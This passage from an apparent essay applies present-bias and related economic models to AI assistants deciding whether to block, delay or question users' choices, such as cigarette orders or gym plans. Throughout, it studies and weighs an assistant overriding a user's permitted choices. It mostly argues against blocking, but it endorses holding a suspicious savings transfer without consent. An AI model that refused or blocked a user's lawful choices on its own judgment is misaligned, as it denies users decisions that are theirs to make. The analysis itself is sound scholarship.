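| Make thinking easier | Fewer slips, same favorite | Little change | A better choice | They prefer the choice they made with help |
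| Offer a commitment device | Refusal, apart from slips | Acceptance if sophisticated, refusal if naive | Refusal, unless it saves effort | They accept it after careful thought |
| Raise all the stakes in proportion | Fewer slips, same favorite | The same choice | More thought and a better choice | They wish they had taken as much care before |

### Forecasts compared with behavior

An assistant that plans a user's week can easily record the user's forecasts of their own behavior. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members of an American gym how often they would go over the next four weeks. On average, members expected to go 12.9 times if they earned $1 a visit. Those who earned nothing went 7.2 times. The $1 payment can explain only a little of this gap, because members expected each extra dollar per visit to add only about 0.67 visits.

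We can learn more from the comparison if we also know how often the person would like to go. For a time-consistent person, the desired, expected and actual numbers are the same. A sophisticated present-biased person might want to go 12 times but expect to go 7 times, and actually go 7. A partly naive one might want to go 12 times and expect to go 10, but actually go 7.

Carrera and colleagues used money to measure how much gym members wanted to go more often. Members valued a payment of $1 a visit at $18.30 but expected to earn only $12.92 from it, which suggests that they also valued the extra motivation to go. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, while members believed theirs was 0.84. But a third of the individual measurements implied that the person wanted to go less often, which the researchers attributed to errors in people's answers. The method therefore works better for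 estimating the average of a large group than for assessing an assistant's single user.

Forecasts can also be too high because people underestimate a task or, like some of the smokers, want to make a good impression. An assistant should compare forecasts with its own records rather than the user's memory. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) have registered a study, *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, of whether people also misjudge how present bias affected their past behavior.

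### Asking about a fresh start

The assistant can check whether past spending or a default is influencing a choice by asking what the person would do if they were starting today. In the aircraft experiment, the questions about finishing and starting the plane described slightly different futures, although Ludwig and colleagues treat the experiment as proof of an error.

The woman's assistant can avoid this problem by asking whether she would pay $1,000 today for the same finished app. A worker who has stayed at a 3% savings rate could say what rate they would pick if the form were blank. The question works badly for smoking. Most smokers would probably not start today, but someone who has never smoked can decline without going through withdrawal.

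### Choices made in advance and on the spot

In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week before they would eat it. When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose the healthy snack. Many economists have taken this as evidence of present bias.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent priorities could produce the same figures. Suppose that a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on 80% of days, and prefers the healthy one by 5 units on the other 20%, when they have overeaten. Someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of day it will be should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know in advance and 62% do, then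 all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62% order the healthy snack in advance, or about 50% of everyone. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten choose the healthy snack.

This explanation needs the occasional craving for healthy food to be more than four times as strong as the usual preference for the other snack, which is possible but perhaps unlikely. The general result is harder to dismiss. Suppose the options lie on a scale, such as hours of work, and people like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Then, knowing how a person ranks all the options in advance, we can rule out time consistency only if, for some pair of options, they always reverse that ranking on the spot. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with options like these that found this pattern.

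Estimates of β are just as fragile. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to do half of a job in the first period but then does 45% of it on average. The same data imply a β as low as 0.15 or as high as 8.17, depending on what the observer assumes the person learned in between. People also vary a lot from one occasion to the next in whether they change their minds. In a food experiment that Strack and Taubinsky cite, stable differences between people explained only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching to unhealthier food. An assistant therefore learns little about a user from seeing them change their mind once.

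Asking people for a price makes the test much better. Suppose that a week ahead, a person would give up $1 to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time, so the healthy snack is worth only $0.20 more to them on average. If they were time-consistent, their advance price would equal that average, whatever they learned in the meantime. This assumes that they pay at some later date and that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they have overeaten.

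### Impatience about work and about money

Using prices raises the question of whether people are also present-biased about money. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) separated present bias about money from present bias about effort in an online experiment over three consecutive days. Participants chose how much typing to do at various wages, on the same day or a later one, and predicted some of their later choices. All the pay arrived on the third day, so it was immediate for choices made that day and delayed for earlier ones.

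Participants took on 14% more tasks when the work was for a later day. The timing of the pay changed the number of tasks by only about 1%.

| | Estimated β | β that participants expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Money | 0.93 to 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.04 |

The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model. When the researchers forced β to be the same for effort and money, they estimated it at 0.71 and participants' belief about it at 0.74, which would mean people foresaw about 90% of their bias. When the model treated effort separately, they foresaw about two thirds. Present bias about effort was statistically significant, while β for money was indistinguishable from 1, so an assistant shouldn't infer from a user's patience about money that the user will also be patient about exercise or paperwork.

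The final sample was only 80 people, after the researchers dropped 21 others whose choices most often broke certain rules. One rule was that people should accept at least as much work for a later day as for an earlier one. The exclusions may therefore have removed people who like to get work over with, such as many of Freeman and Laughren's participants, and so exaggerated the average bias. The design may also have hidden some present bias, because each choice had only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) found more present bias when workers made a single decision that was certain to take effect.

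Cerrone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Fedyk, whose participants expected no present bias in themselves but put other people's β at 0.87. The measured β was between 0.82 and 0.86. An assistant might get a more accurate forecast by asking the user what someone else in their position would do.

### Easier decisions and further considerations

If a choice improves when thinking gets easier, the person may have been confused or short of time rather than impatient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same trade-off resembled foraging. In the experiment where people divided up a chore, giving them an hour to think first lowered their measured discount rate by 16 percentage points.

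Difficulty can produce the usual signs of impatience even when nobody has to wait. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave people tasks with no delay that required calculations similar to those for choices about delayed money. The answers followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern, which was stronger in more complex problems and among people who were less sure of their answers. So an assistant that sees a user make hyperbolic choices about money should first try presenting the options more simply.

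A failed attempt to help people think is weak evidence that they are present-biased, because the help may have been too slight. Aliaev (2025) added one line to a set of choices between money now and more money in two weeks, asking students to think carefully about what the money would make possible. Among the 210 students, those who saw the line were more patient by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. If half of the students saw the line, the margin of error was about 0.27 standard deviations, so the true effect could have been zero or twice as large as the estimate.

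A successful attempt can also be explained in more than one way. An hour's wait gives a person time to think, but it also gives a craving time to fade. Simplifying the options without adding a wait separates these two explanations.

Ludwig and colleagues' stability test goes further by checking whether a choice stays the same under new information or framings. If it changes, the person may only have been unsure. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They might have followed advice to be less patient just as readily. An assistant should therefore present arguments for each side at different times. If the woman with the app agrees with whichever argument she heard last, neither answer is her considered view.

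An assistant can also test the stability of a choice without arguing with the user. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that a doctor's diagnosis is closer to a considered judgment when it follows a mixture of positive and negative cases than when it follows a dozen positive cases in a row. An assistant could similarly compare the groceries a user orders after dinner with those they order when hungry.

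### Commitment devices that people accept by mistake

Carrera and colleagues found that accepting a commitment device can be weak evidence of present bias, even though it looks like strong evidence. They offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went at least a set number of times in four weeks. 64% accepted the condition when the minimum was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16.

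But between 27% and 34% accepted contracts to go fewer times than the same thresholds. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, though nobody needs both for self-control. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or felt some pressure to accept what the researchers offered. Confusion about the wording doesn't seem to be the cause, since leaving out people who failed attention or comprehension checks or chose a plainly worse option barely changed the results.

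Refusal is also hard to interpret. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and warned them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, members became more aware of their present bias but less willing to sign. This makes sense if they also became less confident of reaching the target. A member who is 90% sure of reaching 12 visits gives up $8 on average by accepting the condition, while a member who is 40% sure gives up $48.

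Wanting a contract also didn't predict who would respond to it. The 12-visit contract added 3.5 visits for people who had wanted it and 4.0 for people who hadn't. The researchers estimate that people who accepted contracts lost about $8 to $19 on average, judged by their long-run preferences. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment with a savings account in which low-income clients designed their own savings plans and penalties. Of these clients, 55% defaulted and lost money.

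Accepting a commitment repeatedly is better evidence than accepting it once. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers in which demand for commitment began to match signs of time inconsistency only after workers had used the contracts several times. Similarly, the Filipino smokers who kept making deposits for months gave better evidence than someone who agrees once to a spending cap an assistant suggested.

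### Raising the stakes

Larger stakes should improve a choice if the person had been saving effort, but not if the cause is a constant β. Someone with β = 0.8 who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow will also take $1,000 over $1,100, because they value the later amount at $880. But if the savings were ten times as large for the same effort, the tenant renewing home insurance should start comparing all twelve rivals, because the net gains from checking none, two and all twelve would be $0, $390 and $640.

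The contrast isn't always this clear. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the noise in a forecast doesn't depend on the amount at stake, so patient people who can't picture the future may still look impatient even when the amount is large. A large sum can also change what a person needs, for instance if it would pay off a debt today.

Raising the stakes of only one option is less informative. Gym members who earned $7 a visit went 13.3 times instead of 7.2. This doesn't show that staying at home had been a mistake, since enough money will persuade almost anyone to give up an evening they were enjoying.

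### A worked diagnosis

Omar tells his assistant that he wants to go to the gym three times a week. He goes about once and cancels the other sessions. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, he values a session 0.69 less than an evening at home. If he is present-biased, he wants the long-run benefit, but the exertion puts him off when the time comes. If he is resource-rational, choosing a class, checking the bus times and packing a bag may take more effort than a session is worth.

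The assistant first gives each model a probability of one third. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the probability of what happened next under that model, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

For the first test, Omar forecasts his visits for the week ahead on each of four Sundays, and he falls short every week. For the second, the assistant makes going easier by choosing the classes, planning the route and sending a packing list. Omar then goes to 5 of the next 6 sessions. The chances below are invented for the example.

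| | Boltzmann | Present-biased | Resource-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of falling short in any one week | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of falling short four weeks in a row | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Probability after the first test | 10% | 68% | 22% |
| Chance of going to a session that the assistant has organized | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of going to exactly 5 of 6 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.39 |
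| Probability after the second test | 1.5% | 22.5% | 76% |

The forecasts made present bias the leading explanation, but Omar's response to the help makes it more likely that planning was the obstacle. If the assistant had stopped after the first test, it might have offered him a penalty for missing sessions instead of the bus timetable he needed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chances. If canceling an organized class feels awkward, a present-biased Omar might attend 60% of classes instead of 40%. Present bias would then remain the most likely explanation, at about 60% to 40%. The calculation also treats the four weeks as independent, although one busy month could explain all four misses. And it considers only three explanations, which leaves out others, such as a friend having joined the same class.

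If Omar now accepted a penalty for missed sessions, the assistant should become only slightly more confident that he is present-biased. In Carrera and colleagues' experiment, average take-up was 49%, and it was only about 3 percentage points higher among members who valued a push one standard deviation more. If we assume that Omar would accept with probability 52% if he is present-biased and 49% otherwise, his acceptance multiplies the odds of present bias by 52/49 and raises its probability from 22.5% to about 23.5%.

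The reflective-endorsement model has no column because it gives no probabilities to multiply. To apply it, the assistant would ask Omar whether he is glad to be going more often, and whether he is still glad after considering what he now does less of.

### Two judgments that both hold up

Suppose Omar still disagrees with himself after all this. Every Sunday he values a gym session at 5 more than an evening at home, and every Wednesday evening he values it at 2 less. He predicts both judgments correctly, knows the relevant facts, has a session already organized and doesn't change his mind when he hears further considerations.

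More testing wouldn't help, because the assistant has already measured both judgments accurately. The tests don't show how much weight each judgment should get, just as behavior alone couldn't distinguish a competent planner from a perverse one. If the assistant weights the two judgments equally, the average is 1.5 in favor of going. If it gives Wednesday's judgment more than five sevenths of the weight, Omar should stay at home.

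There are arguments for each side, because Omar considers the whole week on Sunday but knows how tired he feels only on Wednesday. Even if he predicted the tiredness correctly on Sunday and took it fully into account, he could still care more about his health. Economists who judge by long-run value assume his Sunday preference is the right one, as Carrera and colleagues did when they estimated how much worse off the gym contracts made people.

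The assistant can ask Omar on Sunday and again on Wednesday which day's judgment should count. The reflective-endorsement model yields a verdict if he gives the same answer both times, but not if he favors whichever view he holds that day.

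## Deciding whether to act against a choice when the models disagree

An assistant will face conflicting models more often than a user who, like Omar, disagrees with himself. Two or three explanations of the user's behavior may still be plausible after the assistant has done all the testing it reasonably can, and the user is waiting for tonight's order.

### Averaging over the models

Under the Boltzmann model, the woman who smokes on 90% of occasions values a cigarette 2.2 more than going without. If she is present-biased and the delayed harm is 10, a cigarette's long-run value to her is −1.1. If she is resource-rational, a cigarette is also worth −1.1, but resisting it is worth −3.3. For the reflective-endorsement model, we assume that she disowns the habit and, on reflection, also values a cigarette at −1.1.

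The assistant could block the purchase, so that she goes without. It could instead offer help that removes the effort of resisting, such as nicotine patches or a plan for the hours when she usually smokes, and leave her free to decline. The table gives the change in her welfare for each cigarette.

| Model | Blocking the purchase | Offering help |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | −2.2 | 0 |
| Present-biased | +1.1 | 0 to +1.1 |
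| Resource-rational | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Reflective-endorsement, habit disowned | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Average with equal weights | −0.55 | +0.55 to +0.83 |

Blocking hurts the resource-rational smoker, lowering her from −1.1 to −3.3. Help can't hurt the Boltzmann smoker, because she turns it down and goes on smoking. Help benefits the present-biased smoker only if it changes what she does when she decides whether to smoke.

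Blocking does more good than harm on average only if the present-biased and reflective-endorsement models have a combined probability above 2/3, since the possible loss is twice the possible gain. If the woman endorses her habit instead of disowning it, and values a cigarette at 2.2 on reflection, the average benefit of blocking falls to about −1.4.

If she responds to blocking by walking to a shop half the time, and each trip leaves her 0.4 worse off, then blocking gains her 0.35 per cigarette under the two favorable models and loses her 1.3 under the other two. To justify blocking, the probability that one of the favorable models is right must then be higher, at least 79%.

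### How far to trust the average

Whether to block depends on why the resource-rational smoker finds it hard to resist. If the whole 3.3 burden is the strain of self-control, blocking removes it, because she has no cigarettes to resist. Blocking then gains her 1.1 instead of losing her 2.2, and the average rises from −0.55 to +0.28. If the burden is withdrawal, she bears it whether or not there are cigarettes in the house. If it is a mixture of the two, blocking breaks even when two thirds of it is strain.

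The assistant could ask her how she feels on long flights, when she can't smoke. If she hardly thinks about cigarettes, she is probably suffering from strain at home. If she is irritable and can't concentrate, she is probably suffering from withdrawal, which blocking her order would also cause.

A deeper problem is that adding values across models assumes a common scale, which the data don't provide. The figures all assume that α is 1, but her smoking reveals only α multiplied by a difference in value. If we set α to 2 in the Boltzmann and resource-rational models, blocking loses her 1.1 in each, and the average is zero. If we set it to 3, the average is positive. How often she smokes can't tell us which α to use, because all of these versions predict that she smokes on 90% of occasions. Converting the values into dollars doesn't solve the problem, because the price she names for a cigarette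 tonight is another choice, and its meaning also depends on the model.

Equal weights are also questionable. A woman can be present-biased and also disown her habit, so these two models aren't mutually exclusive. If we drop reflective endorsement, which doesn't predict behavior, and weight the other three models equally, the average for blocking is −1.1.

The case for offering help still holds, because help leaves her no worse off under any of the models, and changing the scale can't turn a zero or a gain into a loss. The assistant only has to drop the offer once she has clearly declined, so that it doesn't become a nuisance.

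### Which self has authority

Economists who study present bias often write as if a person were a series of selves, one for each moment. They disagree about which self an outsider should serve.

O'Donoghue and Rabin favor judging choices from the perspective of the long-run self. *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla, 2004) describes this self as an imaginary person who comes before all the person's other selves, makes no decisions and weighs every later self equally. By this standard, each cigarette the woman smokes, including tonight's, leaves her 1.1 worse off. The obvious objection is that nobody has ever been in the long-run self's position.

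Gruber and Kőszegi considered that standard, but they also judged cigarette taxes by the interests of the present self, an approach that critics call the "dictatorship of the present". The woman's present self values tonight's cigarette at 2.2 as she reaches for it, but values a later one at −0.74, because its pleasure and harm are both in the future and she multiplies both by 0.67. She would therefore like the assistant to place tonight's order and block all the later ones. Tomorrow she would like the same exception, so an assistant that always followed her latest wish would never block an order.

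Suppose instead that she has to choose between a block that starts now and no block. Even while she wants to smoke, she accepts the block if it covers at least four later cigarettes that she would otherwise have smoked, because avoiding those is worth 2.9 to her and smoking tonight's is worth only 2.2.

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla prefer the stricter test that a policy should leave no self worse off. A young smoker may welcome an ordinary cigarette tax as a restraint on her later selves, but the tax fails the test because a smoker near the end of her life pays more and has little future left to protect. The test's weakness is that it often gives no answer. O'Donoghue and Rabin complain that it can fail to rank two plans even when nearly every self much prefers one and a single self prefers the other.

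Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a similar test that doesn't assume people have several selves. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. When choices conflict, they advise an observer "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". If the woman always buys from the cheaper of two shops, the assistant can safely switch shops for her. But she sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains, so the test doesn't rank smoking against abstaining.

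Choices alone can't settle the disagreement, as Omar's Sunday and Wednesday judgments showed. An observer may set aside choices that someone made while confused or manipulated, but Bernheim and Rangel want the observer to state the grounds openly. Elsewhere, Bernheim defends relying on choices by arguing that attempts to infer or measure well-being face serious conceptual difficulties.

Ludwig and colleagues give authority to the person's considered judgment. They care about the decision a person reaches, not how long it takes, so an algorithm could do much of the thinking. This is convenient but risky, because the less the woman reflects herself, the more the result depends on the assistant's picture of her. They want algorithms to be "thought partners", not to take decisions away from people. Their example is the consultant in the Save More Tomorrow trial, whose software usually recommended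 the highest contribution the plan allowed. He had noticed that workers who heard this figure tended to do nothing, so he first asked how much more they were willing to save, and capped the recommended increase at 5 percentage points unless they wanted to go further.

Considered judgments also change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks whether a personal AI advisor should hold users to the values they started with or follow the values they have now. Suppose the woman says in January that she wants to quit, and in June that she has made her peace with smoking. She may have changed her mind, or she may be excusing a lapse. Lang thinks the advisor should point out the difference and work through it with her, rather than hold her to January's answer or quietly adopt June's.

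Only the long-run standard would clearly support refusing tonight's order without having asked her. Her present self objects, Bernheim and Rangel's test gives no answer, and Ludwig and colleagues would rather help her decide. A lasting limit that she accepts has much broader support.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Some economists think it is a mistake to search for the right self at all. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize treating inconsistent choices as errors and then working out what the person would have chosen without the errors. They say this means picturing a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent, and nobody has explained how it would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

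One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Suppose he had unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He would know exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he might still find neither better overall and feel drawn to whichever is in front. They can't see what principle of reasoning he would break by taking it. If they are right, removing Joe's errors doesn't uncover a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

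The same worry applies to reflective endorsement. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices among some gambles broke his own theory of rational choice. He described the gambles to himself in a new way, consulted his taste again and reversed one of his choices. Infante and colleagues accept this but see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Describing the gambles another way might have led him to reverse a different choice. A smoker who thinks carefully about her habit may likewise be forming a view rather than discovering one she already had.

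They concede that a household has probably made a mistake if it pays more for electricity when another supplier sells identical electricity for less. They also say that a model with two competing systems in the mind is "perhaps reasonable" for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. A smoker on her fifth attempt to quit fits that description much better than Joe does, so their objection is weaker in her case than in the case of a snack.

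Defenders of the practice have replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, and argues that coherence is enough. On this view, an observer could say that the woman's orders clash with her other attitudes without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her. But the clash alone doesn't show which attitude she should revise. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the critics' main targets, also objected, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* that he didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman supports correcting preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about steering people. With Brynn Welch, he argues that exploiting people's psychological weaknesses, unlike rational persuasion,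 takes away their control over their decisions, even when it is for their own good.

Infante and colleagues would allow economists to remove inconsistencies from preferences for use in a model, as long as the economists don't claim to be correcting anyone. An assistant could likewise use −1.1 as a working figure for deciding what help to offer, but it could not honestly tell the woman that smoking is really worth −1.1 to her.

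### What an outsider would have to know

Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, grants that a person may consist of several selves but argues that this doesn't justify intervention. He borrows Ronald Coase's point about pollution, that protecting one party harms the other. Closing an airport to spare the neighbors the noise, for example, harms the airport and its passengers. Similarly, a smoker harms her later self, but putting the later self first deprives the present one. Someone with inconsistent choices could become consistent by always choosing the patient option or always choosing the impatient one. Whitman adds that some people, such as misers and workaholics, seem to give their future selves too much.

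He also argues that there may be easier remedies than restraint. A person who eats a snack cake, for example, can exercise more the next day. This argument applies better to snacks and savings than to cigarettes. A worker can make up for low saving by retiring a year later, but a smoker has no comparable way to undo the damage to her lungs.

Whitman's most useful point for an assistant is that people already bargain with themselves. The woman may have a rule that she never smokes before noon, or she may allow herself a cigarette only after a run. An assistant that sees only her cigarette orders could treat every pack as a lapse and upset an arrangement that was working. Whitman and the economist Mario Rizzo later argued that planners lack the knowledge they would need to improve on people's own choices. Here, that knowledge would include how much she enjoys smoking, how biased she is, how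 hard she finds it to resist, and what she is already doing about it.

An AI assistant has some of this knowledge because it can see one user's records and ask her questions, whereas a legislature sets one cigarette tax for everybody. Ludwig and colleagues expect algorithms to follow a person's bills and finances continuously and explain them as often as needed. But records don't show how much the user enjoys a cigarette with a friend.

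Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, reply to critics that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter. Similarly, an assistant has to list nicotine patches either above or below cigarettes. Their reply justifies influencing a choice through the order of a list, but not refusing to buy the cigarettes, because the assistant could have bought them.

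### People who restrict other people's choices

People who write rules for an assistant make decisions for strangers. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied how people do this when they have nothing to gain. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which options another person would have. One menu offered a choice of €15 in six months, €2 today plus €12 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. Participants could also send advice, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion.

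Across the menus, participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where participants restricted a menu, they said the other person would be better off as a result. The other person had to rank all three options without knowing which were available, so participants couldn't have been trying to spare them the strain of temptation. That would have been a separate reason for blocking, as it was for one version of the smoker.

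Participants didn't seem to be correcting present bias either. In some rounds the researchers delayed every payment by a week, which removed the temptation of immediate cash. Participants chose more patiently for themselves in these rounds and expected others to do the same. But they still restricted other people just as much, if anything slightly more, apparently because they disapproved of impatience itself.

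Ambuehl and colleagues found that, among participants who removed options, the most patient allowed others to take about €1 less today than the least patient did. If participants had restricted others to protect them from weaknesses they shared, those who struggled most with impatience would have been the strictest. Participants also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, so 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

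Choosing the impatient option in that menu meant giving up €9 of a possible €15, so it is easy to see why participants would want to stop a stranger from taking it. They were also stricter when they learned that the other person was impatient and often regretted it than when the person was impatient and content.

The experiment can't show whether an assistant's designers would also project their own tastes, because designers work in teams, test their products, can find out what users actually do, and have commercial interests that the participants lacked. But the tendency also appeared outside the laboratory, where participants who drank little were more willing to raise alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. People who write rules for AI systems probably have it too. For example, a designer who never skips a workout may be more inclined to write a rule that treats every skipped workout as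 a lapse.

To check for this, a company could ask the staff who write a rule what their own habits are, have them predict how many users the rule would affect, and compare the predictions with the records. If the lightest drinkers wrote the strictest rules about alcohol and underestimated how many users those rules affected, the company would have found the same pattern as Ambuehl and colleagues.

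Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, raise a related concern in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI systems to help people flourish, but they warn that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life can become paternalistic. They propose letting users choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that holds them to their long-term goals.

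### When more than help is justified

An assistant needs much less confidence for some responses than for a refusal because the user can easily undo them. Suppose the bother of confirming her order makes the woman worse off by 0.02 per cigarette and a day's delay makes her worse off by 0.1, whichever model is correct. Suppose also that, if the order is a lapse, she cancels it 10% of the time when asked and 30% of the time after a day's wait, gaining 1.1 whenever she cancels.

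| Response | Expected gain if the order is a lapse, before costs | Cost | Probability of a lapse needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her to confirm | 0.11 | 0.02 in every case | 18% |
| Delay for a day | 0.33 | 0.1 in every case | 30% |
| Block | 1.1 | 2.2 if it is not a lapse | 67% |

The losses are invented, but the ordering should hold for most purchases. Blocking an order can also keep the assistant from learning that it was wrong, because a woman whose cigarettes never arrive may buy them at a shop and stop using the assistant for them. If the assistant instead asks her to confirm the order and she does, it gains some evidence about what she wants.

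The size of the harm also changes the threshold. If the delayed harm of a cigarette is 20 instead of 10, its long-run value for the present-biased smoker is −4.4. If we take 4.4 as the gain from blocking a lapse, the assistant needs only a 1/3 probability of present bias to justify a block. If the harm is below 6.7, smoking is worthwhile in the long run and no amount of confidence in present bias justifies a block. An assistant could therefore justify almost any refusal by assuming a large enough harm, so its estimate should rest on independent evidence. Medical research can supply much of that evidence for smoking, but nothing comparable exists for an unfinished app.

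Even a well-supported diagnosis will be wrong for some people. Suppose an assistant blocks one cigarette for each of 1,000 users, each with a 70% chance of being in a lapse. About 700 people gain 1.1 each and 300 lose 2.2 each, for a total gain of 110, or 0.11 per user. But the 300 have lost something they wanted because they resembled people who didn't want it. A designer who looks only at the average will miss this loss, which the 300 never agreed to bear for the others.

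Getting people's agreement in advance answers this objection better than diagnosing their errors more accurately. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla propose letting smokers buy a license when they start to smoke. The license commits them to paying a cigarette tax later in life, and the government returns the expected tax as a fixed sum. If the tax is $2 a pack and the government expects a smoker to buy 100 packs a year, she gets $200 back however many she buys. She is no poorer overall, but each extra pack still costs her $2 more. She pays for the restraint when she is young and loses nothing when she is older, and smokers who don't think they have a problem can decline the license.

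The drawback, as Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla accept, is that naive smokers would also decline, even if they would later have been glad of the restraint. An assistant can show such a user how accurate her past forecasts were before it offers a limit. She may still decline, since similar information made gym members less willing to accept a contract.

A user who sets a limit should also decide how she can remove it. If the woman caps her cigarettes at one pack a week, she might also require a 48-hour wait before any increase. A craving will usually pass in that time, while a real change of mind will last, so the assistant doesn't have to work out which one it is facing. She never has to wait more than two days for an increase she still wants.

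An assistant should act against a choice without the user's prior agreement, for example by buying patches instead of the cigarettes a smoker ordered, only if the harm is large, the evidence of a mistake is strong and the action is easy to reverse. Smoking does large harm over many years, but a single order doesn't, and the assistant has time to ask. But a user who asks at two in the morning to send all their retirement savings to someone they met online last week could lose the money permanently, and many people in that position are victims of fraud. The assistant could reasonably hold the transfer until morning, even if the user had never agreed to a delay, and tell them immediately about the hold.

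## How AI assistants handle such choices now

Companies use people's choices to teach an assistant what a good answer is, so they rely on a model of human error before anyone asks the assistant to order cigarettes.

### What biased raters teach an assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The company trains a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict the raters' picks. It then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. Companies usually link scores to picks with the Boltzmann model and use the same α for every comparison, so a bias that most raters share looks like something they value.

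Suppose one reply urges the woman with the unfinished app to pay the last $1,000 so that the $9,000 isn't wasted, and another tells her to ignore the $9,000. If three of four raters choose the first reply, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the second at α = 1.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose lowering α for comparisons that look biased. An AI judge estimates the probability that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. As that probability rises, α falls toward 0 and the comparison has less effect on the scores. When a rater avoids a tempting error, α stays close to 1.

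In the example, the judge might set α at 0.05 for the three raters who chose the advice to pay and at 0.95 for the one who didn't. The advice to ignore the $9,000 would then score about 2.5 higher. Because the judge lowers α for only one side, it can overrule most of the raters, which no single α could do. But if all four had chosen the advice to pay, no positive values of α would make the other reply score higher.

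Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using training data in which three out of four comparisons favored the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, a model trained with a fixed α chose the right answer only about 2% of the time. With an adjusted α, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 42% before this training. The gains depended on how well the judge recognized each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the types it recognized more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four types where it did little better than guessing.

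The researchers simulated the biased raters and trained fairly small models, so the method may work less well with real raters, whose mistakes are less regular. It also suits contested choices less well than test questions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They include the sunk cost fallacy among these cases. A judge looking for this fallacy might discount a rater who advised the woman to finish the app because her brother designed it, although that could be a good reason to finish it.

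### What companies want their assistants to do

Companies also publish rules for their assistants that contain assumptions about human error. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic wants its Claude models to consider the "long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It adds that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest at the expense of their long-term interest, which is the worry behind the present-biased model.

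Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. That choice would also be rational under the resource-rational model, since the person is saving effort for something else.

Reflective endorsement is the closest match overall, but Askell and colleagues give Claude little room to block a choice on that basis. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. They also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which presumably includes whether to smoke. An assistant that followed these rules would probably place the cigarette order and might mention the user's wish to quit.

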